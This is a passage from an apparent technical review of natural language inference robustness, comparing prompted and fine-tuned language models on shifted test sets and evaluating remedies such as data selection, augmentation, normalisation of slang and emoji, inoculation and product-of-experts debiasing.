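On the harder sets, the better model accounts for more than 60% of the lead in both cases. Attributing the whole difference between a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted language model to prompting would therefore overstate the benefit of prompting by a factor of about three. This split is approximate because DeBERTa-large was trained on about 550,000 pairs and the language models on 10,000, and because the last column includes the effect of written-out reasoning.

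Stacey and colleagues conclude that small encoders are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research. Average results on the harder sets support this, but results on WANLI do not, since DeBERTa-large scored 61.6% and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 60.6%. The two models performed equally well on the easier sets as a group.

### What counts as a harder dataset

Stacey and colleagues put a dataset in the harder group if their GPT-4o-mini baseline scored below 70% on it. This baseline must be the fine-tuned one, because the first round of ANLI is in the harder group and GPT-4o-mini scored 66.0% on it after fine-tuning but 77.0% when prompted.

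Grouping datasets by the score after fine-tuning biases the comparison, because a dataset is more likely to count as hard if fine-tuning hurt the model on it. Grouping by the prompted score instead moves only the first round of ANLI to the other group. GPT-4o-mini's loss then becomes 4.0 points on the harder sets and 4.7 on the easier ones, so its results no longer suggest that fine-tuning does more damage on difficult data.

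The groups also don't match how hard the data is for Gemini. Prompted Gemini scored 92.3% on COPA-NLI and 85.1% on INLI's implied entailments, which are both in the harder group, but about 73% on SciTail and FEVER-NLI, which are both in the easier one. The paper tries two other groupings, but only to check its methods for choosing training data, not to check the loss from fine-tuning.

Averaging over all 11 shifted sets avoids the problem. Fine-tuning then cost GPT-4o-mini 4.3 points and Gemini 5.0.

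The results on individual datasets are more informative than either grouping. Both models improved by 2 to 6 points on MultiNLI. MultiNLI's genres are new to a model trained on SNLI, but its creators collected and labelled the pairs in much the same way as SNLI's. Both models got worse on ANLI and WANLI by about 6 points on average.

Gemini's largest loss was on INLI's implied entailments, where it fell from 85.1% to 58.8% after fine-tuning. These pairs are all labelled "entailment", even when the hypothesis is something a reader would infer but that need not be true. In one pair, the premise describes whispers following a woman who drops litter on her own lawn, and the hypothesis is that her neighbours dislike how she neglects her property. SNLI's annotators were told to choose "entailment" only for what must be true, so a model that learned their rule could reasonably answer "neutral".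 This part of the loss may therefore come from a change in labelling rule rather than a loss of skill. GPT-4o-mini had no such drop, but it scored only 60.8% on these pairs before fine-tuning.

Training on MultiNLI instead of SNLI changed where GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy:

| Test set | Prompted | Fine-tuned on SNLI | Fine-tuned on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | 84.6 | 72.6 | 85.6 |
| FEVER-NLI | 73.5 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
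| WANLI | 64.9 | 60.6 | 65.5 |
| INLI, implied entailments | 60.8 | 61.4 | 47.1 |
| COPA-NLI | 63.6 | 56.2 | 50.1 |

The model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, which has more varied pairs, stayed close to the prompted one on SciTail, FEVER-NLI and WANLI, so changing the weights need not hurt performance on those sets. However, it did even worse than the SNLI-trained model on COPA-NLI and the implied entailments.

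### Choosing better training examples

Researchers cannot change how OpenAI or Google trains a model through a fine-tuning service, but they can choose the training data. Stacey and colleagues kept the total at 10,000 pairs, which cost about $5 per run for GPT-4o-mini, and replaced up to 15% of the SNLI pairs. Four of their methods select or build harder examples from SNLI itself:

- **Uncertainty sampling** fine-tunes the model once, runs it on 10,000 other SNLI pairs and takes those with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to label i. Entropy is highest when the three labels look equally likely.
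- **Difficulty scoring** has the prompted model rate each pair from 1 to 10 and takes the highest-rated pairs.
- **Joined hypotheses** combine three hypotheses about the same premise into one. The label is "contradiction" if any of the three contradicts the premise, otherwise "neutral" if any is neutral, and otherwise "entailment".
- **Misclassified sampling** takes pairs that the fine-tuned model got wrong.

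The other methods have the language model generate new pairs. In one version, it writes short premises in 51 kinds of text, from song lyrics to legal contracts. In another, it labels existing machine-written texts in MultiNLI's genres. Two more versions use four-sentence premises, and the more complex one prompts the model for hypotheses that depend on more than one part of the premise. To remove doubtful labels, the researchers have the model label each generated pair eight times and keep the pair only if all eight labels agree.

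These are the changes for GPT-4o-mini compared with ordinary fine-tuning, in percentage points:

| Replacement examples | Harder sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|
| Random SNLI pairs | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Uncertainty sampling | +1.45 | +0.65 |
| Joined hypotheses | +1.15 | −0.70 |
| Difficulty scoring | +0.84 | +0.29 |
| Misclassified sampling | −0.23 | −1.01 |
| Generated, MultiNLI genres | −0.72 | +3.57 |
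| Generated, short and simple | −0.81 | +3.66 |
| Generated, long and simple | −1.19 | +2.83 |
| Generated, long and complex | +1.25 | +2.61 |

Misclassified pairs probably failed because many had wrong labels. In a manual check of 50 examples per method, the checker disagreed with the labels of 54% of the misclassified pairs, 24% of those chosen by uncertainty sampling, and 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs.

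Long and complex generation was the only method that clearly helped on both groups. It also raised Gemini's accuracy by 2.8 points on the harder sets and 2.2 on the easier ones, but lowered Command R's accuracy on the harder sets by 1.2 points. Command R trained on pairs generated by GPT-4o-mini, while the other two models used their own.

On the harder sets, better data recovered only about a quarter of the performance that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini had each lost through fine-tuning. The prompted versions still scored 3.9 and 8.1 points higher, respectively. On the easier sets, short and simple generation brought GPT-4o-mini back to its prompted level.

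### Which differences were tested

The paper uses two-tailed bootstrap tests to compare the language models with DeBERTa-large, and to compare each data method with ordinary fine-tuning. It reports no test of the loss from fine-tuning. The published standard deviations between the five GPT-4o-mini runs imply a standard error of at most 0.75 points for the fine-tuned average on the harder sets, so the 5.1-point loss is too large to be explained by variation between training seeds. The prompted average comes from a single run, and the paper doesn't report how much it would change with different worked examples.

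Each of the nine data methods was tested on three averages (SNLI, the harder sets and the easier sets), which makes 27 tests. The paper mentions no correction for multiple testing, and one or two results would be significant by chance. The gains from generated data on the easier sets are the least doubtful, since all four versions raised the average by at least 2.6 points.

The gain from uncertainty sampling was not significant with five seeds, so Stacey and colleagues ran 20. The gain then shrank from 1.45 to 0.94 points but became significant. Two things weaken this result. They chose uncertainty sampling for the larger test because it had done best in the smaller one, and choosing this way tends to favor a method whose first result was lucky. Also, about four fifths of the 0.94 points come from COPA-NLI, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.9%. On the other five harder sets, the average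 gain was about 0.2 points.

### Reversals and hidden rules

Other experiments test whether a model can apply a rule to new cases. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that fine-tuning generalised less well than prompting on reversals and other rule-based inferences. In a reversal, the model must use a learned fact in the opposite direction. For example, a model fine-tuned on the sentence "Anna Lund is the mayor of Tarby" may fail to answer who the mayor of Tarby is. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can find the fact there and reverse it.

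The reversal result is weaker evidence about NLI than it may seem, because an NLI test includes both the premise and the hypothesis in the input. The fine-tuned model learns how to label pairs and never has to recall a training example and reverse it. The result suggests that prompts have an advantage when the test depends on facts from the examples, and none of the NLI tests above does.

In *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, Yin, He and colleagues (2024) gave seven models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters problems with a hidden simplification, such as a long arithmetic expression in which one large term is always multiplied by zero. They compared fine-tuning on 1,600 examples with prompts containing up to 32 examples. Prompting was better for all seven on code, logic and relations between entities. On arithmetic, fine-tuning was better for four of the seven, by 21 to 40 points.

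They also tested one model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, on problems from outside the range of its examples. On arithmetic, the fine-tuned version fell from 89.9% to 32.1% and the prompted one from 63.4% to 34.5%. The fine-tuned version lost twice as many points and ended slightly below the prompted one. On the logic problems, the fine-tuned version scored 0.1%, possibly because it stopped giving answers in the expected form.

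*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages, in which fixed rules determine which strings are valid. This makes it clear what is in-distribution, and the model cannot have seen the test strings in pretraining. A model passes if it gives valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones. Fine-tuning did better than prompting in-distribution, and the two did equally well out-of-distribution. Prompting was more sensitive to which symbols the language used, even when the rules were the same.

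### Clinical trials

Kebdi, Longuépée and colleagues (2026), in *Impact de l’affinage de modèles génératifs pour l’inférence en langue naturelle*, compared prompting and fine-tuning on NLI about clinical trials. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, and fine-tuned both with LoRA. One dataset, NLI4CT, has statements about reports of breast cancer trials, with 1,700 training and 500 test pairs. The other, NLI4PR, asks whether a patient meets a trial's entry criteria. The training and test data come from the same source, so this study measures the in-distribution gap only. These are the best macro-F1 scores for each method, averaged over three seeds:

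| | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI4CT, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| NLI4CT, Phi-4 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| NLI4PR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 65.9 | 76.3 |
| NLI4PR, Phi-4 | 76.1 | 70.9 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning came first every time, but the size of its lead depended on the prompt used for comparison. It raised Phi-4's score on NLI4PR by 14.0 points over the plainest prompt, but by only 0.8 points over the best zero-shot prompt. Comparing prompting and fine-tuning on the same model can therefore still be unfair if the prompt is poor.

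On NLI4PR, asking the models to reason step by step raised Qwen's zero-shot score by 4.8 points and lowered Phi-4's by 10.1, compared with the same prompt without that request. Written-out reasoning could therefore have helped or hurt the prompted models in Stacey and colleagues' experiment.

Kebdi and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare fine-tuning with few-shot prompting on NLI4CT, and reported the discordant counts. For Phi-4, the fine-tuned version alone was right on 56 pairs and the prompted version alone on 43 (p = 0.227). For Qwen, the counts were 77 and 55 (p = 0.067). They correctly conclude that the difference is not significant, but 500 pairs are too few to show that it is small. The 95% confidence intervals for fine-tuning's advantage in accuracy run from −1.3 to 6.5 points for Phi-4 and from −0.1 to 8.9 for Qwen.

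### Whether the studies conflict

Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning matched or beat prompting on HANS, while Stacey and colleagues found that it did worse than prompting on most of their shifted test sets. These results do not contradict each other, because the experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter.

One difference is how well the models could already do the task when prompted. Most of the OPT models scored close to guessing on HANS, so fine-tuning could not lower their scores much, whereas GPT-4o-mini and Gemini already did the task well. Gemini's results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning lowered its score most on the two sets where its prompted score was above 85%, and raised it most on MultiNLI's mismatched genres, where training on SNLI taught it something useful.

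There is little evidence that the **amount of training data** explains the difference between the studies, though it is an obvious candidate because one used 16 examples and the other 10,000. Within each study, more data did not reduce accuracy on the difficult sets. The larger OPT models did better on HANS with 128 examples than with 16, and GPT-4o-mini's average on the harder sets stayed flat from 5,000 to 20,000. Neither study covers the range in between, where a model might go from learning the task's format to learning the peculiarities of one dataset.

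The kind of shift explains some differences even within one study. Fine-tuning on SNLI improved results on MultiNLI, which follows similar labelling rules, but worsened them on datasets that follow other rules or contain pairs that people wrote to fool a trained classifier. HANS tests only whether the model relies on word overlap, and 16 examples may be too few to teach it that shortcut.

A single experiment could separate these explanations by fine-tuning one current model on 16, 128, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and comparing it with a prompted copy. Both versions would use reasoning in the same way, or not at all. They would be tested on the same datasets, including HANS, MultiNLI and ANLI, and checkpoints and prompts would be chosen using only in-distribution data.

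## Informal text, and training on the same changes

A researcher can test models on rewritten examples from an existing dataset, keeping the original labels, instead of using a new dataset. Each model's accuracy on the original examples is then the baseline for its accuracy on the rewritten ones. The researcher also knows exactly what changed, which makes it easier to find the cause of a drop in accuracy and try a remedy.

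In *TextFlint*, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) provide a toolkit with 80 such rewrites for 12 language tasks, from typing errors to the style of Twitter posts. They distinguish these rewrites from adversarial attacks, which use the tested model's scores to search for an edit that causes an error. A rewrite needs no model, so the resulting test set, unlike ANLI, isn't selected to be hard for one side of the comparison. The toolkit also applies the same rewrites to training data to make models more robust to them.

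Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, used this toolkit for an early comparison of prompted and fine-tuned models. These are accuracies on MultiNLI pairs before and after rewriting, in percent, with GPT-3.5's averaged over three prompts:

| Rewrite | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sentence added | 64.3 → 34.0 | 90.6 → 71.0 |
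| Number changed | 68.1 → 51.6 | 88.6 → 53.7 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 70.1 → 79.0 | 93.5 → 70.4 |

The starting accuracies differ because each rewrite can be applied to only some of the pairs. GPT-3.5 fell to chance when a sentence was added, so prompted models are not always more stable than fine-tuned classifiers. GPT-3.5's gain in the last row is hard to interpret because replacing a word with its opposite can change the correct label. Chen and colleagues note that, on a related task, this rewrite turned matching pairs into contradictions. A model can score well on such a test just by answering "contradiction" more often.

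### Slang, emoji and filler words

Aluguvelly used four rewrites that imitate casual messages and should leave the label unchanged:

- **Slang** replaces phrases with informal ones, such as "going to" with "gonna" and "friend" with "homie".
- **Emoji** replace common nouns and verbs, on average 3.2 words per SNLI pair.
- **Filler words** add one of nine expressions, such as "deadass", "no cap" or "tbh", to the end of the hypothesis.
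- **Combined** applies all three.

Aluguvelly generated every version once, before training any classifier, so all the models had the same test pairs. These are the accuracies without any remedy, in percent:

| Model and dataset | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, SNLI | 89.07 | 87.97 | 80.93 | 80.19 | 75.88 |
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI | 93.12 | 92.80 | 85.12 | 89.77 | 82.14 |
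| GPT-4o-mini, SNLI | 87.90 | 87.33 | 83.01 | 86.26 | 81.59 |
| ELECTRA-small, MultiNLI | 81.51 | 80.83 | 80.97 | 75.54 | 76.11 |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 90.55 | 90.06 | 89.80 | 87.57 | 87.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MultiNLI | 82.55 | 82.55 | 82.36 | 81.85 | 81.53 |

Slang has little effect, but on SNLI, emoji and filler words push ELECTRA below GPT-4o-mini, although ELECTRA led on the original pairs. RoBERTa never falls behind GPT-4o-mini, even though it loses 11.0 points on the combined version and GPT-4o-mini loses only 6.3. RoBERTa's lead is significant everywhere except on the combined SNLI pairs.

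The emoji lowered scores only slightly on MultiNLI. Aluguvelly suggests that GPT-4o-mini was robust there because it had probably seen more varied text in pretraining. But ELECTRA also lost only half a point, so the emoji may have replaced fewer words in MultiNLI than in SNLI. The emoji dictionary covers words like "man" and "running", which are common in SNLI's photo captions and probably rarer in MultiNLI's government documents. Aluguvelly reports the number of words replaced only for SNLI, so this explanation is a guess.

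Each rewrite changed every pair it could, and Aluguvelly expects smaller drops in real use. If a share s of the inputs have a filler word and the rest resemble the original SNLI pairs, ELECTRA's lead over GPT-4o-mini is roughly 1.17 − 7.24 × s points, so ELECTRA falls behind once s exceeds about 16%.

### Two ways to fail

ELECTRA's tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. The vocabulary lacks the emoji, so the tokenizer replaces each one with the same "unknown" token. In the emoji version of SNLI, 93.6% of the pairs contained at least one unknown token, with an average of 2.9 per pair. ELECTRA therefore gets the same input for a dog emoji as for a cat emoji, and training cannot teach it the difference.

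RoBERTa's tokenizer can represent any character as bytes, so it never produces an unknown token. It splits emoji into several pieces instead, which raised the number of tokens per word by 16.7%. RoBERTa still lost 8.0 points, nearly the same as ELECTRA's 8.1, so unknown tokens can't be the only reason classifiers fail on emoji.

The filler words cause a different problem. Both tokenizers can represent them, but they never occur in the SNLI or MultiNLI training data, and the classifiers have not learned to ignore them. In one pair, the premise describes two boys from opposing teams playing football, and the hypothesis is "boys play football deadass". ELECTRA labelled the pair a contradiction.

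That error is typical. ELECTRA labelled 14% of the true entailments as contradictions when the text contained filler words, compared with 4% when it contained emoji. For neutral pairs, the figures were 17% and 9%. One possible cause is the filler "no cap", which contains a negation word, and negation is a known shortcut to "contradiction" in SNLI. But "no cap" appears in about a ninth of the pairs, so even if ELECTRA labelled all of those pairs "contradiction" because of it, that would explain only about 6 of the 8.9 points that ELECTRA lost. Accuracy for each filler word would show how much "no cap" contributes.

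### Normalisation and augmentation

Aluguvelly tried two remedies, separately and together. **Text normalisation** turns slang and emoji back into ordinary words and deletes filler words before the text reaches the tokenizer. It requires no retraining. **Augmentation** adds rewritten copies of training pairs with their original labels. Each pair had a 50% chance of being copied, and each copy received a randomly chosen rewrite. The copies increased SNLI's training set from 550,000 pairs to 825,000.

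These are the results on SNLI, in percent:

| Classifier and remedy | Original | Emoji | Filler words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, none | 89.07 | 80.93 | 80.19 | 75.88 |
| ELECTRA, normalisation | 89.05 | 88.71 | 82.36 | 84.43 |
| ELECTRA, augmentation | 89.41 | 84.67 | 89.44 | 84.50 |
| ELECTRA, both | 89.24 | 88.96 | 89.26 | 88.93 |
| RoBERTa, none | 93.12 | 85.12 | 89.77 | 82.14 |
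| RoBERTa, normalisation | 92.97 | 92.70 | 90.63 | 91.02 |
| RoBERTa, augmentation | 92.94 | 92.74 | 92.91 | 92.78 |
| RoBERTa, both | 93.00 | 92.87 | 92.89 | 92.88 |

For ELECTRA, normalisation works on emoji because it turns them back into words before the tokenizer can discard them. Augmentation works on filler words because they appear in the training data with all three labels, so the classifier learns that they carry no information about the label. The combined version contains both emoji and filler words, so either method alone recovers only part of the loss.

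Aluguvelly writes that normalisation beats augmentation on emoji for both classifiers, but RoBERTa scored 92.74% with augmentation and 92.70% with normalisation. Augmentation recovered 95% of what RoBERTa had lost to emoji and only 46% of what ELECTRA had lost. This supports the explanation based on tokenizers, in which RoBERTa can learn what each emoji means and ELECTRA can't. ELECTRA may have recovered as much as it did by learning that unknown tokens in matching positions of the premise and hypothesis usually stand for the same thing.

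The normalisation results for filler words are puzzling. Aluguvelly reports that the filter finds every filler word in the test. Deleting them all would restore the original text, so ELECTRA should score about 89%, but it scored 82.36%. For both classifiers, normalisation recovered only about a quarter of the loss on SNLI, as if the filter had missed most of the filler words. The test contained no new expressions, so the result isn't explained by Aluguvelly's point that a fixed list can't handle them. Augmentation's advantage on filler words may therefore come from a faulty filter, since a working filter would match augmentation on this test by construction.

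### Is the gap a training choice?

With both remedies, ELECTRA rose from 75.9% to 88.9% on the combined SNLI pairs, passing GPT-4o-mini's 81.6%. On the combined MultiNLI pairs, it rose from 76.1% to 82.1%, which is not significantly different from GPT-4o-mini's 81.5%. Aluguvelly attributes the robustness gap to the choice of training rather than to limited capacity.

The recovery shows that ELECTRA's 14 million weights are enough to handle these rewrites. However, much of the recovery on emoji came from normalisation, which involves no training. The choice of encoder also matters, since RoBERTa outperformed GPT-4o-mini on every version without any remedy. The gap that training closed was therefore specific to ELECTRA, the smaller classifier.

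ELECTRA received normalised text, with the emoji turned back into words, but GPT-4o-mini received the emoji. If normalisation had restored GPT-4o-mini to its original 87.9% on SNLI, ELECTRA's lead on the combined version would be 1.0 points instead of 7.3. With the same recovery on MultiNLI, ELECTRA would trail by 0.4 points.

In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) ran the missing control on a different kind of rewrite. They trained language models to rewrite maths and science questions in an emotional tone without changing the quantities. The same models then turned the emotional versions back into neutral language without seeing the originals. On the maths word problems in GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 90.9% with the emotional versions and rose to 93.3% with the neutral rewrites, recovering about 60% of the loss.

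Telling a model to ignore the style works less well than changing the text. Dokme and colleagues tested such an instruction on eight models. It helped two, made no difference to one and increased the accuracy loss for five. They also tested paraphrases without emotion, which had no consistent effect on accuracy, so rewording alone did not cause the drop. How the emotion is added may also matter. According to *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), putting an emotional sentence before an otherwise unchanged prompt rarely affects accuracy much. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini lost fewer points on SNLI when a filler word was added (1.6) than when emoji replaced words (4.9).

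ELECTRA's lead over GPT-4o-mini doesn't depend entirely on normalisation. When trained with augmentation alone and tested on the same unnormalised text as GPT-4o-mini, it still led by 2.9 points on the combined SNLI pairs, 3.2 with filler words and 1.7 with emoji. Each lead is more than three times its unpaired standard error. The results therefore still support the claim that training can reverse the gap on these rewrites, but with a lead of about 3 points rather than 7. A fair test of the full system would also run GPT-4o-mini on the normalised text, and could include a few labelled rewritten pairs in its prompt as a counterpart to augmentation.

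Aluguvelly used a single zero-shot prompt and apparently one training run, and acknowledges that worked examples or step-by-step reasoning could change the comparison in either direction. The prompt named the three labels without defining them or explaining SNLI's conventions, such as the assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. Worked examples might convey these conventions, but they may not improve the score. In the experiment by Stacey and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored only 85.0% on SNLI with three worked examples.

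The study doesn't report how much results vary between training seeds, and the variation may be large. RoBERTa with augmented training scored 33.8%, the level of guessing, until Aluguvelly added a warm-up, a phase in which the weight updates start small. A run for the combined remedy converged to 93.0% without a warm-up, although the study defines that remedy as the same augmented training with normalisation added only at test time. Either this run also normalised its training text, as Aluguvelly's account of the difference implies, or two runs of the same training ended 59 points apart by chance.

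The results therefore apply only to these trained classifiers and this prompt. A claim about fine-tuning and prompting in general would need perhaps ten seeds per remedy, several prompts, and a bootstrap that resamples seeds, prompts and premises together. ELECTRA's 13-point gain on the combined SNLI pairs would probably remain, but the differences of less than a point on MultiNLI could easily change sign.

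Aluguvelly assumed, without a human check, that the rewrites keep every label. But Gui and colleagues had people rate the plausibility and grammaticality of their rewrites, and Dokme and colleagues filtered out questions whose content had changed. Some of Aluguvelly's rewrites may not keep the label. Some of the emoji stand for several words, and "lowkey", which the study's glossary defines as "kind of, somewhat", could weaken a hypothesis.

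Augmented classifiers are good at predicting the original labels, but their recovered accuracy doesn't show whether those labels are still right for the rewritten pairs. Augmentation trains a classifier to give the original label even where a reader of the rewritten pair would choose another. GPT-4o-mini has no such training and would be marked wrong for agreeing with the reader. Several people could label a few hundred rewritten pairs, without seeing the originals, to measure how often the original labels still hold.

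**Margins of error.** Aluguvelly reports 95% margins of 0.3 to 0.5 points for every accuracy, but these appear to be standard errors. With 9,842 independent examples, the standard errors for ELECTRA's accuracies of 89.07% and 75.88% are 0.31 and 0.43 points. The 95% margins should be 1.96 times as large, or 0.62 and 0.85 points. If so, the published margins make the accuracies seem more precise than they are, but they don't affect the significance tests, which use the discordant examples instead. Recomputing the intervals from the stored answers would show whether the margins are wrong.

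The claim of "statistical parity" on MultiNLI needs an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance, because the data on the combined version support equivalence within 2 points but not within 1. Aluguvelly also misstates a size comparison, describing ELECTRA as 25 times smaller in the discussion of GPT-4o-mini, when it is 25 times smaller than RoBERTa.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Aluguvelly used the same word lists for the test, the augmentation and the normalisation, which is the most serious limit on the conclusion. All nine filler words in the test also appeared in the augmented training data. If the rewrites were about equally common in that data, each filler word occurred in at least 10,000 training pairs. A classifier could have learned to ignore those nine expressions without becoming better at handling informal text in general.

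There is an established method for interpreting recoveries of this kind. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, take a classifier that fails on a challenge set, train it further on a small number of examples from that set, and test it again on new examples of both the original and the challenge data. They distinguish three outcomes:

| Challenge accuracy | Original accuracy | Interpretation |
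|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Stays high | The original training data lacked such examples |
| Stays low | Stays high | The model itself has a weakness |
| Usually recovers | Falls | The two datasets conflict, or the challenge set has shortcuts of its own |

They applied the method to sets made by rewriting MultiNLI pairs. One set adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true". After training on 100 examples, the older ESIM network regained over 90% of its lost accuracy on both sets and remained accurate on the original pairs. Spelling errors led to the second outcome, even for a version of ESIM that processed individual letters.

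A set about numbers had the third outcome. ESIM recovered completely after 100 examples but lost accuracy on MultiNLI. A network is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the set. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral.

Like the first two sets, Aluguvelly's filler-word set adds meaningless words to the end of the hypothesis. "And true is true" is plain formal English, so ELECTRA's problem may be with unexpected endings rather than slang. Adding "to be honest" instead of "tbh" would test this. With augmentation, ELECTRA scored 89.4% both on the original pairs and on those with filler words. This is the first outcome, which points to a gap in SNLI's training data. On emoji, RoBERTa also had the first outcome, but ELECTRA fell between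 the first and the second because training can't fix its tokenizer.

Inoculation adds a few hundred examples after the original training, while Aluguvelly mixed about 275,000 rewritten copies with all the original pairs. This difference may explain why augmentation didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary text. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) trained RoBERTa-large on 100 to 300 altered examples from a task about tables after its main training. The model improved on altered examples but did worse on the original test sets. Repeating Aluguvelly's experiment with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies would show how much augmentation ELECTRA needs.

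*Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021) tested four models on eight kinds of change and found that augmentation helps a model more against changes it is more sensitive to. Aluguvelly's results on filler words fit this pattern, as ELECTRA gained 9.3 points from augmentation and RoBERTa gained 3.1. ELECTRA's results on emoji are an exception, again because of its tokenizer.

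### Does the recovery extend to new words?

A classifier that recovers on a challenge set after further training may have learned patterns specific to that set rather than the kind of inference it is meant to test. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, raise this objection to inoculation and test it by introducing controlled differences between the further training data and the test data. They study two kinds of inference, using a BERT classifier already trained on MultiNLI.

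One tested number comparisons, such as inferring that a table with 3 apples on it has more than 2. When the training and test examples covered the same wide range of numbers, BERT did well after training on about 10,000 examples, which under the inoculation method would indicate a gap in MultiNLI. But when Rozen and colleagues trained it on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. BERT had apparently memorised pairs of numbers instead of learning to compare them.

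The other kind was the switch between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". BERT did about as well on verbs missing from the further training as on verbs included in it, though training on simple sentences didn't fully prepare it for complex ones. A classifier can therefore generalise to new words in one task but fail to generalise to new numbers in another, and we can't tell which has happened from the recovery alone.

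The same control would be easy to add to Aluguvelly's study. An experimenter could leave three of the nine filler words out of both the augmentation and the filter, test only on those three, and rotate until each word has been left out once. Accuracy near 89% would mean ELECTRA had learned to ignore unfamiliar endings, while accuracy near 80% would mean it learned only the words on the list.

The normaliser would leave emoji outside the dictionary in place, and ELECTRA's tokenizer would turn them into the same unknown token as any other emoji. Based on the existing results, accuracy should then fall from 89.0% to roughly 84.7%, the accuracy with augmentation alone, which is only slightly above GPT-4o-mini's 83.0%.

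Success with new words would not show how well the remedy works on real messages, which combine many changes at once. Research on machine translation has produced conflicting evidence on a similar question. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Belinkov and Bisk found that models trained on one kind of error did badly on others, and that only training on people's real errors prepared a model for real errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) disputes the second finding. Training on the right kinds and amounts of artificial errors, including deleted and inserted letters, substantially improved translation of text with real errors and did little harm on clean text.

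Adding artificial slang to the training data might therefore help on real messages, but only a test on real messages can show whether it does. People would have to write or collect premises and hypotheses in their own informal style and label the new pairs. Unlike rewritten pairs, these would have no original version to serve as a control. An experimenter could create one by having people translate each pair into formal English, checking that the label still holds, and giving both versions to both models.

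## Training a classifier not to rely on shortcuts

Augmentation works when researchers know how the test data will differ and can produce training examples with the same changes. Mitigation training instead keeps the original data and changes how the classifier learns from it, so that shortcuts such as word overlap have less influence. The general robustness methods in BOSS barely improved performance on ANLI and WANLI, but most did not target a particular shortcut.

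### Product of experts

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained NLI classifiers with the help of a deliberately limited one:

1. Train a biased classifier on features related to the shortcut, such as which words the premise and hypothesis share. Then freeze its weights.
2. Train the main classifier on the full text. For each label, multiply the two classifiers' probabilities, rescale the products so that they add up to 1, and compute the loss from the result.
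3. Discard the biased classifier and test the main one alone.

This is a product of experts. With bᵢ as the biased classifier's probability for label i and pᵢ as the main classifier's, the combined probability is

qᵢ = bᵢ × pᵢ / (b₁ × p₁ + b₂ × p₂ + b₃ × p₃)

and the loss is −log q for the correct label. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer proposed the same approach independently and tried several other ways to combine the classifiers.

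*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a talk by He (2022), includes two sentence pairs that show the effect. "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love dogs", while "The bird is red" entails "The bird is not green". Suppose the biased classifier relies only on negation and gives both pairs a probability of 0.8 for contradiction and 0.1 for each other label. Suppose also that the main classifier, early in training, gives the correct label 0.5 and each other label 0.25.

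| | Dogs | Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | contradiction | entailment |
| Biased classifier's probability for it | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Main classifier's probability for it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Combined probability | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Loss in ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Loss with product of experts | 0.12 | 1.70 |

Training raises the main classifier's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 − q, which is 0.11 for the dogs and 0.82 for the bird. The pair that contradicts the shortcut therefore has about seven times as much influence on that score, whereas the two would have equal influence in ordinary training. The main classifier learns nothing from a pair if the biased classifier is certain of the correct label, and training proceeds as usual if the biased classifier gives all labels the same probability.

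Deleting the pairs that a shortcut can solve lowers accuracy much more. When He and colleagues removed every pair that a biased classifier based on word overlap, negation and length got right, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 51.7%. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) removed entailments with high word overlap and contradictions with negation in the hypothesis. Ordinary training on the remaining pairs gave 58.9% on MultiNLI and 54.3% on HANS, while the paper's proposed method gave 65.3% and 71.9% on the same reduced data. Deletion loses useful information because negation and shared words often help determine the correct label, even though they are not enough to determine it alone.

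### Results on HANS

He and colleagues tried three biased classifiers with BERT. The F1 scores below are averages over the three parts of HANS, for the non-entailment label:

| Features of the biased classifier | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS non-entailment F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.5 | 6.7 |
| The hypothesis alone | 84.3 | 48.1 |
| All the words, without their order | 82.1 | 48.3 |
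| Word overlap, negation and length | 81.7 | 57.7 |

The last version lowered the MultiNLI score by 2.8 points. A talk by He lists the F1 for ordinary training as 36.4, which would make the gain 21 points instead of 51. But the paper's F1 scores for ordinary training on the three parts are 7.8, 0.4 and 11.9, which average 6.7, and the talk's other three F1 scores match the paper.

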